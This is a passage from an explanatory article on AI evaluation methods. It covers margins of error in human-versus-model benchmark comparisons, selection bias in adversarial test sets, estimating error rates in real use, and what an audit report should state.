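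The 1.8-point gap between people and Claude Fable was not good evidence that people were better. With about 200 questions and a score near 82%, the model's margin of error is about 5 points. The human score is even less certain. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, it comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for their average would be about 8 points, so nine people are too few for a comparison this close. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) offers guidance for studies that compare people with machines.

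The original gap also came partly from how the makers chose the questions. Epoch AI notes that they wanted questions that were fairly easy for people but hard for the models of the time. Later models that match people on those questions have lost a known weakness, but they may not match people at everyday reasoning, because the questions weren't chosen to be typical of it.

### From a failure rate to errors in ordinary use

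Because of the same selection, a failure rate does not predict how often users will see errors. Suppose 2% of users' questions lack a necessary fact, and a model answers half of those anyway. An audit containing only such questions would produce a failure rate of 50%, but this weakness would affect only 1% of the model's replies to users.

To get from one figure to the other, an auditor has to know how common each kind of question is:

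errors in use = sum over all kinds of question of (share of use × error rate)

An adversarial test set doesn't measure how often questions of its kind come up in real use. It gives a fair estimate of the error rate on those questions only if its items are typical of their kind, which they aren't if the test's makers kept only the ones that fooled a model. The error rate in real use could also be higher than the rate on the test, since users may leave out facts in ways the test's makers didn't think of.

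A random sample of real conversations, used with permission, would supply the missing information. People could mark which conversations need the skill and check the model's replies in those. They could also record how much harm each error would do, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong price in a puzzle.

A random sample of real conversations can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs on average once in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example. People may also avoid tasks that they know a model does badly, so the sample doesn't show what would happen if they trusted it more. An adversarial test set is better for studying rare failures because it can include hundreds of similar cases, but an auditor who wants to estimate risk needs both the test set and the sample.

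### What an audit report should state

Readers can judge an audit's conclusion only if the report gives them these facts:

- Claim: the skill tested, and the result that the auditor decided beforehand would count against it.
- Items: how the auditor wrote or selected them, which models influenced the selection, how many items the auditor discarded and why, and some complete examples.
- Answer key: who checked it, how often they disagreed and, for puzzles, proof that a solution exists.
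- Model and settings: the exact version, the date of the test, the full prompt, the reasoning effort, the token limit and any tools.
- Grading: the grader's error rates on each kind of reply, with separate counts for wrong, unfinished, blocked and badly formatted replies.
- Comparisons: results on the unedited items and on answerable controls, and the scores of people who worked under similar conditions, including how many people took part.
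- Uncertainty: the number of independent items, the number of runs and the margin of error.
- Exposure: whether the items or the method were public before the developer trained the model.
- Scope: the kinds of question and the models to which the conclusion applies, and whether anyone has measured how often such questions arise in real use.
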